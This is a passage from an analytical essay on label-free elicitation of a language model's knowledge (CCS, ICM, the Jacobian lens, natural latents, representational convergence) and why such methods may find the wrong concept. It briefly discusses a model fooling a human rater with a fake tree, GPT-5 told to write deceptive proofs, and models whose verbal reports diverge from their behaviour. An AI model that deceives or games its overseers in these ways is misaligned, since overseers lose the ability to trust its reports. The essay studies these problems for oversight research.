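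ICM came within a point of the gold labels, so a question in human terms need not hold a model to human accuracy.

But the knowledge was not deeply hidden. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the model with no examples, so it had already connected what it knew to the question. One would expect this of a model trained on text, because guessing who is writing helps predict what they will write next. MuZero's knowledge is at the other extreme, and the experiment did not test cases like it.

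Some of the accuracy could also come from memorized training data. Researchers have used this collection of blogs since 2006, and pretraining may have included some posts along with facts about their authors. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data. They give several reasons not to worry about contamination, but most concern the other datasets. One of their reasons is that the models did little better than chance on the benchmarks before elicitation, but this isn't true for the blogs if the 75% figure is right.

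### What a benchmark can measure

The blog experiment needed a category that people already had and answers that somebody could supply. Any benchmark needs both, though the answers can come from an unexpected source.

| Question | Why people cannot answer it | How the answer becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Did a man write this post? | Readers can't judge from the text | The author reported it |
| Is this retina a woman's? | Specialists see no difference | Patient records |
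| Will this event happen next month? | It lies in the future | Somebody waits a month |
| Is this conjecture true? | Nobody has found a proof | Somebody checks a proof |

A model can beat every human expert on all four. But people wrote each question, so even a perfect score would not be evidence about knowledge that the questions leave out.

Language models have solved some open mathematical problems. In one respect this is better evidence than the blog experiment, because the models could not have memorized answers that nobody knew. But the results did not come from label-free elicitation. They also remain within human concepts, because mathematicians stated the problems and a proof that people can check has to define any new idea in terms they understand. A proof could introduce a useful concept this way, but its readers would then understand the concept too.

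A machine concept can still affect a score indirectly. For example, some networks recognise a patient's sex from the retina, and a distinction that humans have not named may contribute to their accuracy. The score alone is not enough to tell whether it does, and writing a test question about the concept requires identifying it first.

The developer of CCS named the lack of good evaluations as the main obstacle to showing that the method recovers superhuman knowledge. The respondent suggested training on consistency alone and saving the labels for validation. If a method needed the labels to do well, one should suspect that it was fitting the labelled cases. This check would be useful, but people could still only label questions whose answers they can find out.

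### What a model can put into words

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining the model itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks inside Anthropic's Claude models for a difference similar to one in people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their posture. Anthropic makes this comparison in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which introduces the study.

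Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is inclined to output, both immediately and later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the activation of the last layer at the same or a later token t′, and E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of tokens. The average removes effects that depend on one context. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 points in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another, it contributes nothing to the lens for "spider".

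This gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction. At any point in a text, only about 25 of these directions are active at above-chance levels, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest includes many features for syntax and low-level bookkeeping. Variance measures the size of a signal, not its information content, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that a model cannot express 90% of the information it represents. A concept can also lie partly inside and partly outside the set of directions.

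The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To see which part of a concept's representation matters for reporting, they split it into the part that the lens directions capture, usually 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. When they replaced only the lens part with that of another item, the new item entered the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing only the remainder, at the same strength, did so in 5% of trials, and even this effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers.

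The most relevant experiment for label-free methods is about line length. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been using the line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared while the model was reading the passage, and in one example it answered "46". Numbers appeared more often when the model had to give only the first letter of the number. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, these answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The results were similar across eleven passages.

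This supports the optimistic side of the exchange about CCS, because the model used a quantity without putting it into words, and a question was enough to make it available. Another example suggests that the information need not start as ordinary language. When the input was a protein's raw sequence, the lens showed words for the protein's biological function.

A different test gives more reason for caution. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. A model's report can therefore rely on different information from the rest of its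 behaviour. The researchers caused the difference here, and it is unclear whether it often arises without such interference. If it does, a method that reads the information used for reports could return a confident and consistent answer that contradicts the model's own predictions.

All the concepts in these tests have human names. The basic lens has one direction for each token, so it can miss a familiar concept whose name takes several tokens, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. It has no direction for a distinction without a name, like the one between kinds of tissue in the drug case. Such a distinction might show up as a loose group of related words, like the "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" that the lens showed after the model had read only the word "shark". Someone who saw "inflamed", "scar" and "healthy" together for the same tissue sample might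 suspect that the model was representing something else, or might think it was uncertain.

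## How far a stronger model's concepts could differ from human ones

A lens built from words cannot show distinctions that have no words, so it cannot show how many of them a model uses. The argument for a ceiling requires that the model use some that matter. Its third premise is that a much stronger model has knowledge that human concepts do not express. That premise could be incoherent, or it could be coherent but false of the models people build.

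### A language nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in a 1974 essay, "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", that the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes no sense.

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. Two schemes are entirely different only if nobody can translate any significant part of one language into the other.
2. Something other than translation must then tell us that the alien sounds or marks are a language at all.
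3. The usual suggestion is that a language organises the world (or our experience of it), or that it fits the world.
4. Organising requires separate things to organise. One can organise a wardrobe by arranging the shirts and shoes, but not by leaving the contents alone and organising the wardrobe itself. A language that sorts things like shirts and shoes already has enough in common with ours for translation to begin.
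5. A set of beliefs that fits all the possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true through translation, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Without any translation, we have no grip on the claim that the alien sentences are true.

Davidson was also wary of claims that translation partly fails. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", which is a similar kind of boat. The friend has either misjudged the boat or uses the word differently, and we can decide which only by assuming that most of the friend's other beliefs are right. Davidson saw no sharp line between a different concept and a different opinion. But he did not deny that local differences occur, and he thought that the more we share with someone,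 the more clearly we can describe how we differ.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He noted that some people never develop past a mental age of nine and can never understand many truths, such as the general theory of relativity. He then imagined a world where everybody was like this. If a philosopher there suggested that the world contains things none of them could ever understand, a critic might use Davidson's argument to say that the suggestion makes no sense, but we can see that the philosopher would be right. Nagel concluded that other beings might understand things we never could, as we understand things these people never could, and that truths beyond our grasp could exist even if no such beings did.

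The example works because we are more capable than these people and can name what they are missing. Nobody can give an example of what humans in general are missing, so the last step is only an analogy. It is still persuasive, because there is no reason why humans should be able to understand everything that is true.

Davidson's argument counts against the possibility of a mind that shares nothing with us, but a language model that answers ordinary questions correctly shares a lot with us. The argument still allows for partial gaps, like the one in Nagel's example. The people in that example share most everyday concepts with an adult. They could ask the adult any of their questions and get correct answers, but they would face a coverage limit because none of their questions would be about relativity.

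### When the world itself favours a concept

How far a real model's concepts differ from human ones depends partly on whether different minds tend to learn the same concepts from the world. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, because these concepts summarise the information that stays relevant far from its source.

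In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that because babies learn a word from a handful of examples, they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when one mind can be sure that its concept exists in another, despite the kind of indeterminacy Quine described.

In the mathematical version, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable of their own. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

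- Mediation: once Alice knows Λ, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough on its own to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from either of two distant regions, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one region provides no further information about the other.

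If Alice's variable Λ satisfies both mediation and redundancy, then any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation determines Λ. Each observation carries complete information about Λ, so Λ is part of what the two observations share. Bob's variable must capture everything they share, because otherwise they would still be dependent given his variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. His variable determines Λ under both choices only if each observation determines Λ, which is the redundancy condition.

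The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. Suppose a yes-or-no property of a patient is equally likely to be present or absent, and one tissue sample reveals it with 90% reliability. After seeing one sample, Alice still lacks 0.47 of the original 1 bit, so redundancy fails badly. If each observation consists of five such samples with independent errors, she lacks only about 0.04 bits. Different minds should therefore share the concepts that leave traces in many places.

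This is a good reason to expect a strong model to have counterparts for many human concepts, but it is much weaker evidence against extra machine concepts. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, whereas a superhuman model predicts better than people do. In the invented drug case, the two sides disagree about the outcome that matters most. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one requires a value that each of the two observations determines with certainty and that accounts for the whole connection between them. A distinction that appears in only one observation fails this test.

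Even where the theorem applies, it says only that Bob's variable contains the information, not that a probe could read it.

### One model of reality, or many

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two networks overlap in which items they treat as similar. Suppose a collection contains captioned pictures of a robin, a sparrow, a penguin and an aeroplane. A vision model might place the robin closest to the sparrow and the aeroplane, while a language model given only the captions places it closest to the sparrow and the penguin. One of the robin's two nearest neighbours is the same in both models, so its score is 0.5. The overall score is the average over all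 items.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly. They then compared vision models with language models on images and captions from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that both models shared. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely, but the score never rose above 0.16. That is about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement.

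Huh and colleagues' main explanation for convergence among models is that few representations are good for many tasks at once. As models learn to do more, the number of workable representations shrinks, and a preference for simple solutions shrinks it further. If this is right, strong models will resemble one another, but they will resemble people only if human concepts are close to the representations the models converge on. Huh and colleagues cite similarities between networks and brains in support, but they also note that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could make models humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

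### How much of the convergence survives

Two statistical effects can make large networks look alike when they are not. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with the number of values in each activation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recorded how high the best score got by luck. If the real score is 0.30 and the threshold set by the shuffled scores is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

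They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. A global measure, which compares the similarities between all items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with language ability before the correction and 0.45 after. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language ability increased, the models' representations matched more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

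You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on these links also grew with capability, even though the network spans the whole collection. The agreement weakened when they also required shared links to have similar lengths. However, their stricter settings are very demanding. At the middle setting, a shared link whose length differs by 5% between the two models counts for less than 0.01 of a full match.

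A more damaging criticism is that the collection was too small. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection, and two models may agree simply because it contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at the larger sizes. A large collection can offer more than one sensible match. The nearest match for a photograph of a car might be another car in the same pose, while the nearest match for its caption might be the same make of car in any pose.

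Agreement on broad categories held up when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the total. Longer captions raised agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that the remaining difference lies partly in how the models arrange information, not just in what the captions leave out. Recent language models did not continue the original upward trend when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

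Some similarity between models may come from the design of the networks rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones, for models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Random networks presumably preserve similarities between the input texts, so a high score doesn't require any concepts.

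A shared pattern of similarities also does not settle what a concept is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night, correlations alone do not determine whether it represents only horses or both horses and badly lit cows. Similarly, a concept of diamonds and a concept of things that look like diamonds would have nearly the same neighbours in any ordinary collection of photographs, even though the difference between them is what matters in the vault.

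Models and humans still agree on coarse categories and on many relations between items. This is evidence against a model with wholly alien concepts, but it is little evidence about fine distinctions, such as one that picks out a kind of tissue humans have not named.

### Why the gap might widen

Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, expects a model's concepts to move further from ours as it becomes more capable. Gao's example is the concept of a tree. People use some mental procedure to decide whether an object is a tree, and a good enough fake will fool them. Modelling this procedure, including its mistakes, helps a model predict human writing. Modelling what is really a tree, meaning what people would count as one after studying biology for as long as they liked, helps much less.

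The model also has to predict the world as well as it can, and nothing forces it to use human categories to do so. The model might have a separate humanlike part just for predicting people. Gao compares the difficulty to that of a person beside a computer that simulates every molecule in a scene. The person knows what "tree" means but still has to work out which molecules make one up.

In Gao's optimistic case, "really a tree" is useful in the model's own picture of the world, or easy to derive from it, because some abstractions are universal. This is close to Wentworth's hypothesis, and a sizeable share of Gao's remaining hope rests on it. Gao expects the model's picture to diverge from the human one as capability grows, but this is an intuition, and Gao gives no measurement or proof. One possible reason for the divergence is that coarse categories suit minds with little memory and attention,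 and a system that can track more detail needs them less.

Strong models' concepts could converge with one another while growing less like ours. As the models approached this common endpoint, their concepts might seem to move towards human ones while the models were still weaker than people, but would later seem to move away.

### What the comparisons with people show

As vision models improved, they seem to have become more like monkey brains and then less like them. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares these models with monkey brains and human judgements. In one comparison, researchers used a model's activations to predict how neurons in a visual area of the monkey brain respond to images. The predictions improved with the model's accuracy at recognising objects until accuracy reached about 70% on ImageNet, a standard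 collection of photographs, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate models, the predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model with superhuman accuracy on a version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as a small model from 2019.

People marked the parts of a photograph that they found important for recognising the object, and Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each model's decision. The model that matched people best captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and agreement dropped sharply for more accurate models.

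The more accurate models relied on things like background textures and watermarks, which people can name but do not normally use to recognise an object. The experiment therefore shows that better models can come to rely on different features, but not that those features lie outside human concepts. The researchers also narrowed the gap by training models to attend to the parts that people had marked, which made the models more humanlike and better at predicting the neurons.

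The evidence from language models is mixed. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s, such as furniture and birds. The researchers grouped the items by how similar their representations were in each model, then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input representations and about 0.55 at the best layer. Model size mattered little, and BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

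The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was also closer to its representation of "bird", and for most models the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. But this test measures distances between representations of single words, and a model might rank birds correctly if asked.

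Shani and colleagues also scored how well each set of groups balances brevity against spread, the distance of items from the centre of their group. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, and they interpreted this as a sign that models compress more aggressively while people keep more nuance. However, the comparison favours the models because the algorithm that formed their groups chose them to minimise spread, which is part of the score.

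*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, with human ratings of meaning on ten dimensions, including animacy and space. Larger models came closer to the human structure, though not equally on every dimension, and size explained about 16% of the variation in similarity. The other four models were all significantly closer to the human structure than GPT-3.5 was, so much of the trend may come from one weak model.

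None of these results shows a widening gap between language models' concepts and human ones. But every comparison used items that people already have categories for, so the results are more relevant to the fit limit than to the coverage limit.

### Human text and rewards for results

Training on human text strongly favors representing human concepts, because people use them in almost every sentence the model has to predict, but it doesn't favor representing only those concepts. Gao points out that predicting internet text is a strange task that people are very bad at. Much of the text consists of computer logs and other material that no person wrote. The model also has to treat "tree" with and without a capital letter as separate objects, while the different meanings of the word share the same tokens. So a language model probably keeps human concepts as it grows, and may add others.

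A model can then answer a human question in human terms while relying on something else for its own predictions, as in the experiment with the Spanish passage. This is better for label-free methods than losing the human concepts, but fluent answers in human terms are no evidence that the model knows nothing beyond them.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes removes part of the pressure to stay close to human concepts. If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests or a proof is correct, training can reinforce any internal distinction that helps, whether or not humans use it. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, shows that this kind of training can produce concepts new to grandmasters. However, a language model starts from human text, and developers often penalise it for moving far from its pretrained state. How much its concepts change probably depends on how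 long the training lasts and how strong the penalty is.

A reader of Gao's post suggested that rewards from people would bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. A model that earns approval for cutting down trees would have to learn which real objects people mean by "tree". Gao replied that the model would only have to satisfy the person watching, who might accept a papier-mâché tree instead of a real one. Rewards from actual outcomes avoid this weakness, but they don't require the model to connect its distinctions with human words.

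There is almost no direct evidence of how far a stronger model's concepts could differ from human ones. Koepke and colleagues measured language models' similarity to vision models, not to people. They found that recent language models did not follow the older trend, even when the comparison left out models with training beyond pretraining, so later training does not explain the result. The comparisons by Shani and colleagues required access to internal representations, so they excluded closed frontier models.

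Researchers could run a more informative test with existing methods. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes collecting 35,000 judgements from each of 77 models about which items in a set of three belong together, and comparing the resulting structure with one built from human judgements. This requires only a model's answers, so it would also work on closed models. Researchers could build triplets from material such as tissue samples instead of household objects, then collect judgements on them from specialists and from a single model before and after long reinforcement learning on outcomes. If the model's judgements moved away from the specialists' while its predictions improved, that would be the first real sign of the gap that the third premise assumes.

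## When a question fails to pick out the intended concept

The human concepts in a question can restrict what a method elicits, but they can also give it too little guidance. A model that represents the intended concept usually represents many others that sort the same inputs just as consistently, and a few words may not determine which one a label-free method finds. This problem already appears in models that are far from superhuman.

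### Consistency fits every labelling

CCS was built on the hope that few features other than truth would satisfy its rule that a statement and its negation get opposite values. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies this rule.

Take any property, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it does not, and define a probe by

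p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and each has a probe with zero loss. A second theorem shows that changing any probe's answers to any chosen questions, by replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p, leaves the loss exactly the same. This requires a small correction to the loss so that it treats high and low probabilities alike.

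The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training might favour truth anyway. But using only linear probes does little to rule out such probes on the training questions. If each activation contains more numbers than there are questions, some direction will fit almost any labelling of them. The direction CCS finds then depends on what stands out most in the activations.

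Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and film reviews like those in the original CCS experiments. Their prompt introduced Alice, an expert on review sentiment whose answers everybody copies. It then gave a review, Alice's opinion of it (randomly positive or negative) and the question "What do you think?" CCS and two standard unsupervised methods found the review's sentiment when the prompt did not mention Alice, but predicted her opinion when it did. A probe trained on the correct answers worked well even with Alice in the prompt, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

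The prompt includes the statement that everybody copies Alice, so agreeing with her is arguably the right way to continue the text. The probes may also have tracked something simpler than her opinion, namely whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end. Either way, they did not find the sentiment of the review.

One of the developers of CCS suggested that only a few features in a model would resemble truth, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so extra consistency rules would not exclude them, just as they would not exclude a human simulator.

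### The shortest labelling wins

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability, the main part of ICM's score, as their answer to this criticism. It does rule out most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, because a model that sees some questions labelled by their number of letters will hardly guess the next label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* provides a mathematical account of which labellings remain attractive. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as

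χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where aₙ is the answer to the n-th question and P is the probability that the pretrained model gives it after the earlier answers. Without its minus sign, χ is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to somebody who holds the same model. The most coherent answers are therefore those with the shortest description in the model's terms.

In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauces someone puts on burgers and fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both and 17.5% to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mustard is the most likely sauce for burgers considered alone, at 35%. But mayonnaise on both takes 1.7 bits to describe, versus 2.5 for mustard and ketchup, so coherence favours mayonnaise.

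Suppose that, before seeing any labels, a model gives a probability of 1 in 32 to a rival concept and about 1 in a billion (2⁻³⁰) to the intended one, and that either concept would determine every label. Encoding the labels for 100 claims then takes about 5 bits if they follow the rival, about 30 if they follow the intended concept, and about 100 if they are random. The intended concept does much better than random labels but still needs 25 more bits than the rival. Adding 900 unlabelled claims doesn't help, because the two totals stay at 5 and 30. Rewording the question could help, but only if it improved the odds of the intended concept against the rival by a factor of more than 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

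If a human concept takes a long description in a model's terms and a rival concept takes a short one, a method that maximises coherence should select the rival, even though the model can represent both. This is an inference from the theory, and the paper does not state or test it.

The inference applies less directly to ICM, which predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. In a long list, the other labels are enough to identify the rule, so the remaining label is almost certain under either concept and the 25-bit difference barely affects the score. But ICM starts from only eight labelled examples, and the model would presumably recognise a short rule sooner than a long one then.

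### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* assumes that some gold labels are available. A method picks the answers that maximize accuracy on those labels minus a penalty that grows with the length of the answers' description. This length depends on a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set of answers. According to the theorem, the prior closest to the process that produced the correct answers guarantees the highest accuracy. The paper treats a pretrained model as the best prior available in practice because it has learned from an enormous sample of text.

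Several assumptions limit what follows for label-free methods:

- The guarantee may fail with some probability δ, and the proof requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the typical description length in bits. For a description of 30 bits, δ must be far below one in a billion, so the theorem is about extremely unlucky outcomes.
- The theorem maximises a lower bound on accuracy. Another method could have a worse guarantee and still do better on ordinary data, as the paper acknowledges, and its experiments do not compare coherence with other penalties.
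- Label-free methods leave out the accuracy on gold labels. The paper conjectures that maximising coherence alone can achieve the same thing, since the pretrained model has already absorbed its training data, but supports this only with a heuristic argument.

A related result in the paper shows how the guarantee weakens when the correct answers take longer to describe. With N gold labels and correct answers that take L bits, accuracy is at least

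1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 labels and a δ of 1%, this guarantees about 88% accuracy if L is 30 and 65% if L is 300. If L is 3,000, it guarantees nothing. Actual accuracy could still be high, but the guarantee no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Truth need not take a long description in a model's own concepts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world where each training sequence contains two facts, and a single hidden variable determines whether the sequence is accurate or corrupted. A model that infers this variable from the first fact predicts the second better, so training favors representing truth. The paper notes that in natural text, truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

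*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* also argues that most false belief systems clash with the pretraining data and therefore take more bits to encode. In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately deceptive. The small model assigned the deceptive solutions higher probability individually, but they fit less well with other solutions on the same topic. This is encouraging, although GPT-5 was explicitly told to deceive, and its deception may not resemble deception that arises in training. The paper leaves open whether such signals are enough to single out one set of answers.

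### A preference for the sun

Elicitation can also miss a short concept if the question gives no hint of it. Wen and colleagues designed the poem test to be impossible, using pairs of poems by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The hidden preference was for that poem, but the instruction asked only for the better one, and ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that their algorithm cannot elicit a concept unless it is "salient" to the model, and the model's idea of a good poem does not involve the sun.

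The word "better" does not favour "mentions the sun" over "mentions the moon" or "rhymes", although each is a short concept that the model could presumably pick up from a few examples. ICM may have found a coherent ranking by ordinary literary quality instead. If quality were unrelated to mentioning the sun, this ranking would agree with the hidden preference half of the time, so accuracy at chance does not show that the method found nothing.

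### Concepts that lose even when the question names them

In the experiments by Canavan and colleagues (February 2026), the prompts named the intended concept. The first set used the smaller Llama model and pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and the prompt asked which was more correct. The researchers then added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense.

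Like the Alice experiment, the professor experiment is somewhat artificial, because a professor's opinion is normally good evidence and only the random assignment made it worthless. LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, is closer to real use. Its statements are labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning, as it should. But nearly every method still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

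A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether many of these statements are true, so political leaning would be the only strong signal left. This explanation works less well for a third dataset, of comments on news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, which is usually clear from the text. Yet all but one of the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The exception was bootstrapping, which the researchers ran in place of the more compute-intensive ICM. On LIAR, though, bootstrapping had followed political leaning like most of the other methods.

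Political leaning and toxicity are familiar concepts with their own labels, so the researchers could identify what the methods had found instead of the intended concept. If the methods had found a concept that the model uses but humans don't, the researchers would have seen only low accuracy.

### Confident answers to questions without one

For some questions, no choice of concept gives a right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative claims, for example that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic part of personal liberty. People disagree about these claims, and the researchers used a chatbot to rewrite them so that none had an objective answer. Each method then took its answers from the larger Llama model. Ideally, correct solutions would receive very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and normative claims scores in between.

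To measure this, they imagined drawing scores equally often from the mathematics and the politics, and computed

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on mathematics and Var(X) the variance of the whole mixture. The result is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. No label-free method reached 0.6, although some separated correct from incorrect solutions fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two sets have the same average, a relative confidence of 0.6 means that the political scores are still spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones.

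The methods failed in different ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues say that some had only learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping treated political opinions like ordinary facts and classified every liberal answer as correct. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for each normative claim, did much better. The activations must therefore have contained enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently, though perhaps only because one kind mentions politics and the other mentions numbers.

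This resembles the fit limit on a small scale. The question had no right answer, but the methods gave one anyway, with about as much confidence as on arithmetic. The cause is different, because people disagree about these claims, whereas under the fit limit the model's distinctions don't match those in the question. But the user could be misled in a similar way. In the invented drug case, someone might ask whether a tissue sample is inflamed when the model has no exact counterpart for "inflamed". A method could then answer using a nearby distinction, such as the number of immune cells, much as bootstrapping replaced "correct" with "liberal", and its confidence would not reveal the substitution.

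### Easy labels and groups of predictors

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which adds easy labelled tasks. They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping that the direction it learned would also indicate truth on harder questions. They trained another probe using both these labels and the CCS loss on the hard questions.

Easy labels should help a good deal in terms of description length. A rival such as political leaning has nothing to do with comparing numbers, so it would agree with each easy label only half the time. Each label would then add one bit to the rival's total, and 26 labels would more than cancel its 25-bit advantage. This assumes that the model uses a single rule for numbers and for politics, which may be wrong, because on LIAR neither the probe trained on easy labels nor the combined version avoided political leaning.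 Easy labels also don't help against a rival that answers the easy questions correctly, such as a human simulator, which would get the number comparisons right.

The other remedy combines up to 256 predictors, since one of them might track the intended concept even if the most salient one does not. Some ensembles used random directions in the activations, and others used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which contrast pairs differed most. One weighting method favored predictors that agreed with the ensemble so far, which presumably strengthens the wrong concept if most of them track political leaning. The other favored predictors that performed well on the easy labels, giving a predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

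On LIAR, every method except the PCA ensembles tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. But the ensembles failed on the news comments, and the version weighted by easy labels did not rank the mathematics solutions well in the mixture with politics. Ensembling therefore helps on some data, but a user without gold labels could not tell which. The researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and those may do better.

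### Too little framing and too much

Wording, easy labels and consistency rules help pick out a concept by adding information about it. When this information comes from people, it describes a human concept. Information that excludes political leaning can also exclude a machine concept that nobody has named.

Suppose the users in the drug case ask whether tissue is inflamed and supply 100 labeled textbook samples. If the model's unnamed distinction disagrees with the textbook on 30 of them, the labels count heavily against it. The users are then more likely to get reliable answers about inflammation, but less likely to encounter the distinction that predicts who will respond to the drug. With fewer labels, the method might settle on the unnamed distinction, but it would present the result as an answer about inflammation. The users would then learn something false about inflammation and nothing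 about the new concept. Less framing therefore leaves the target undetermined and doesn't by itself reveal what the model knows.

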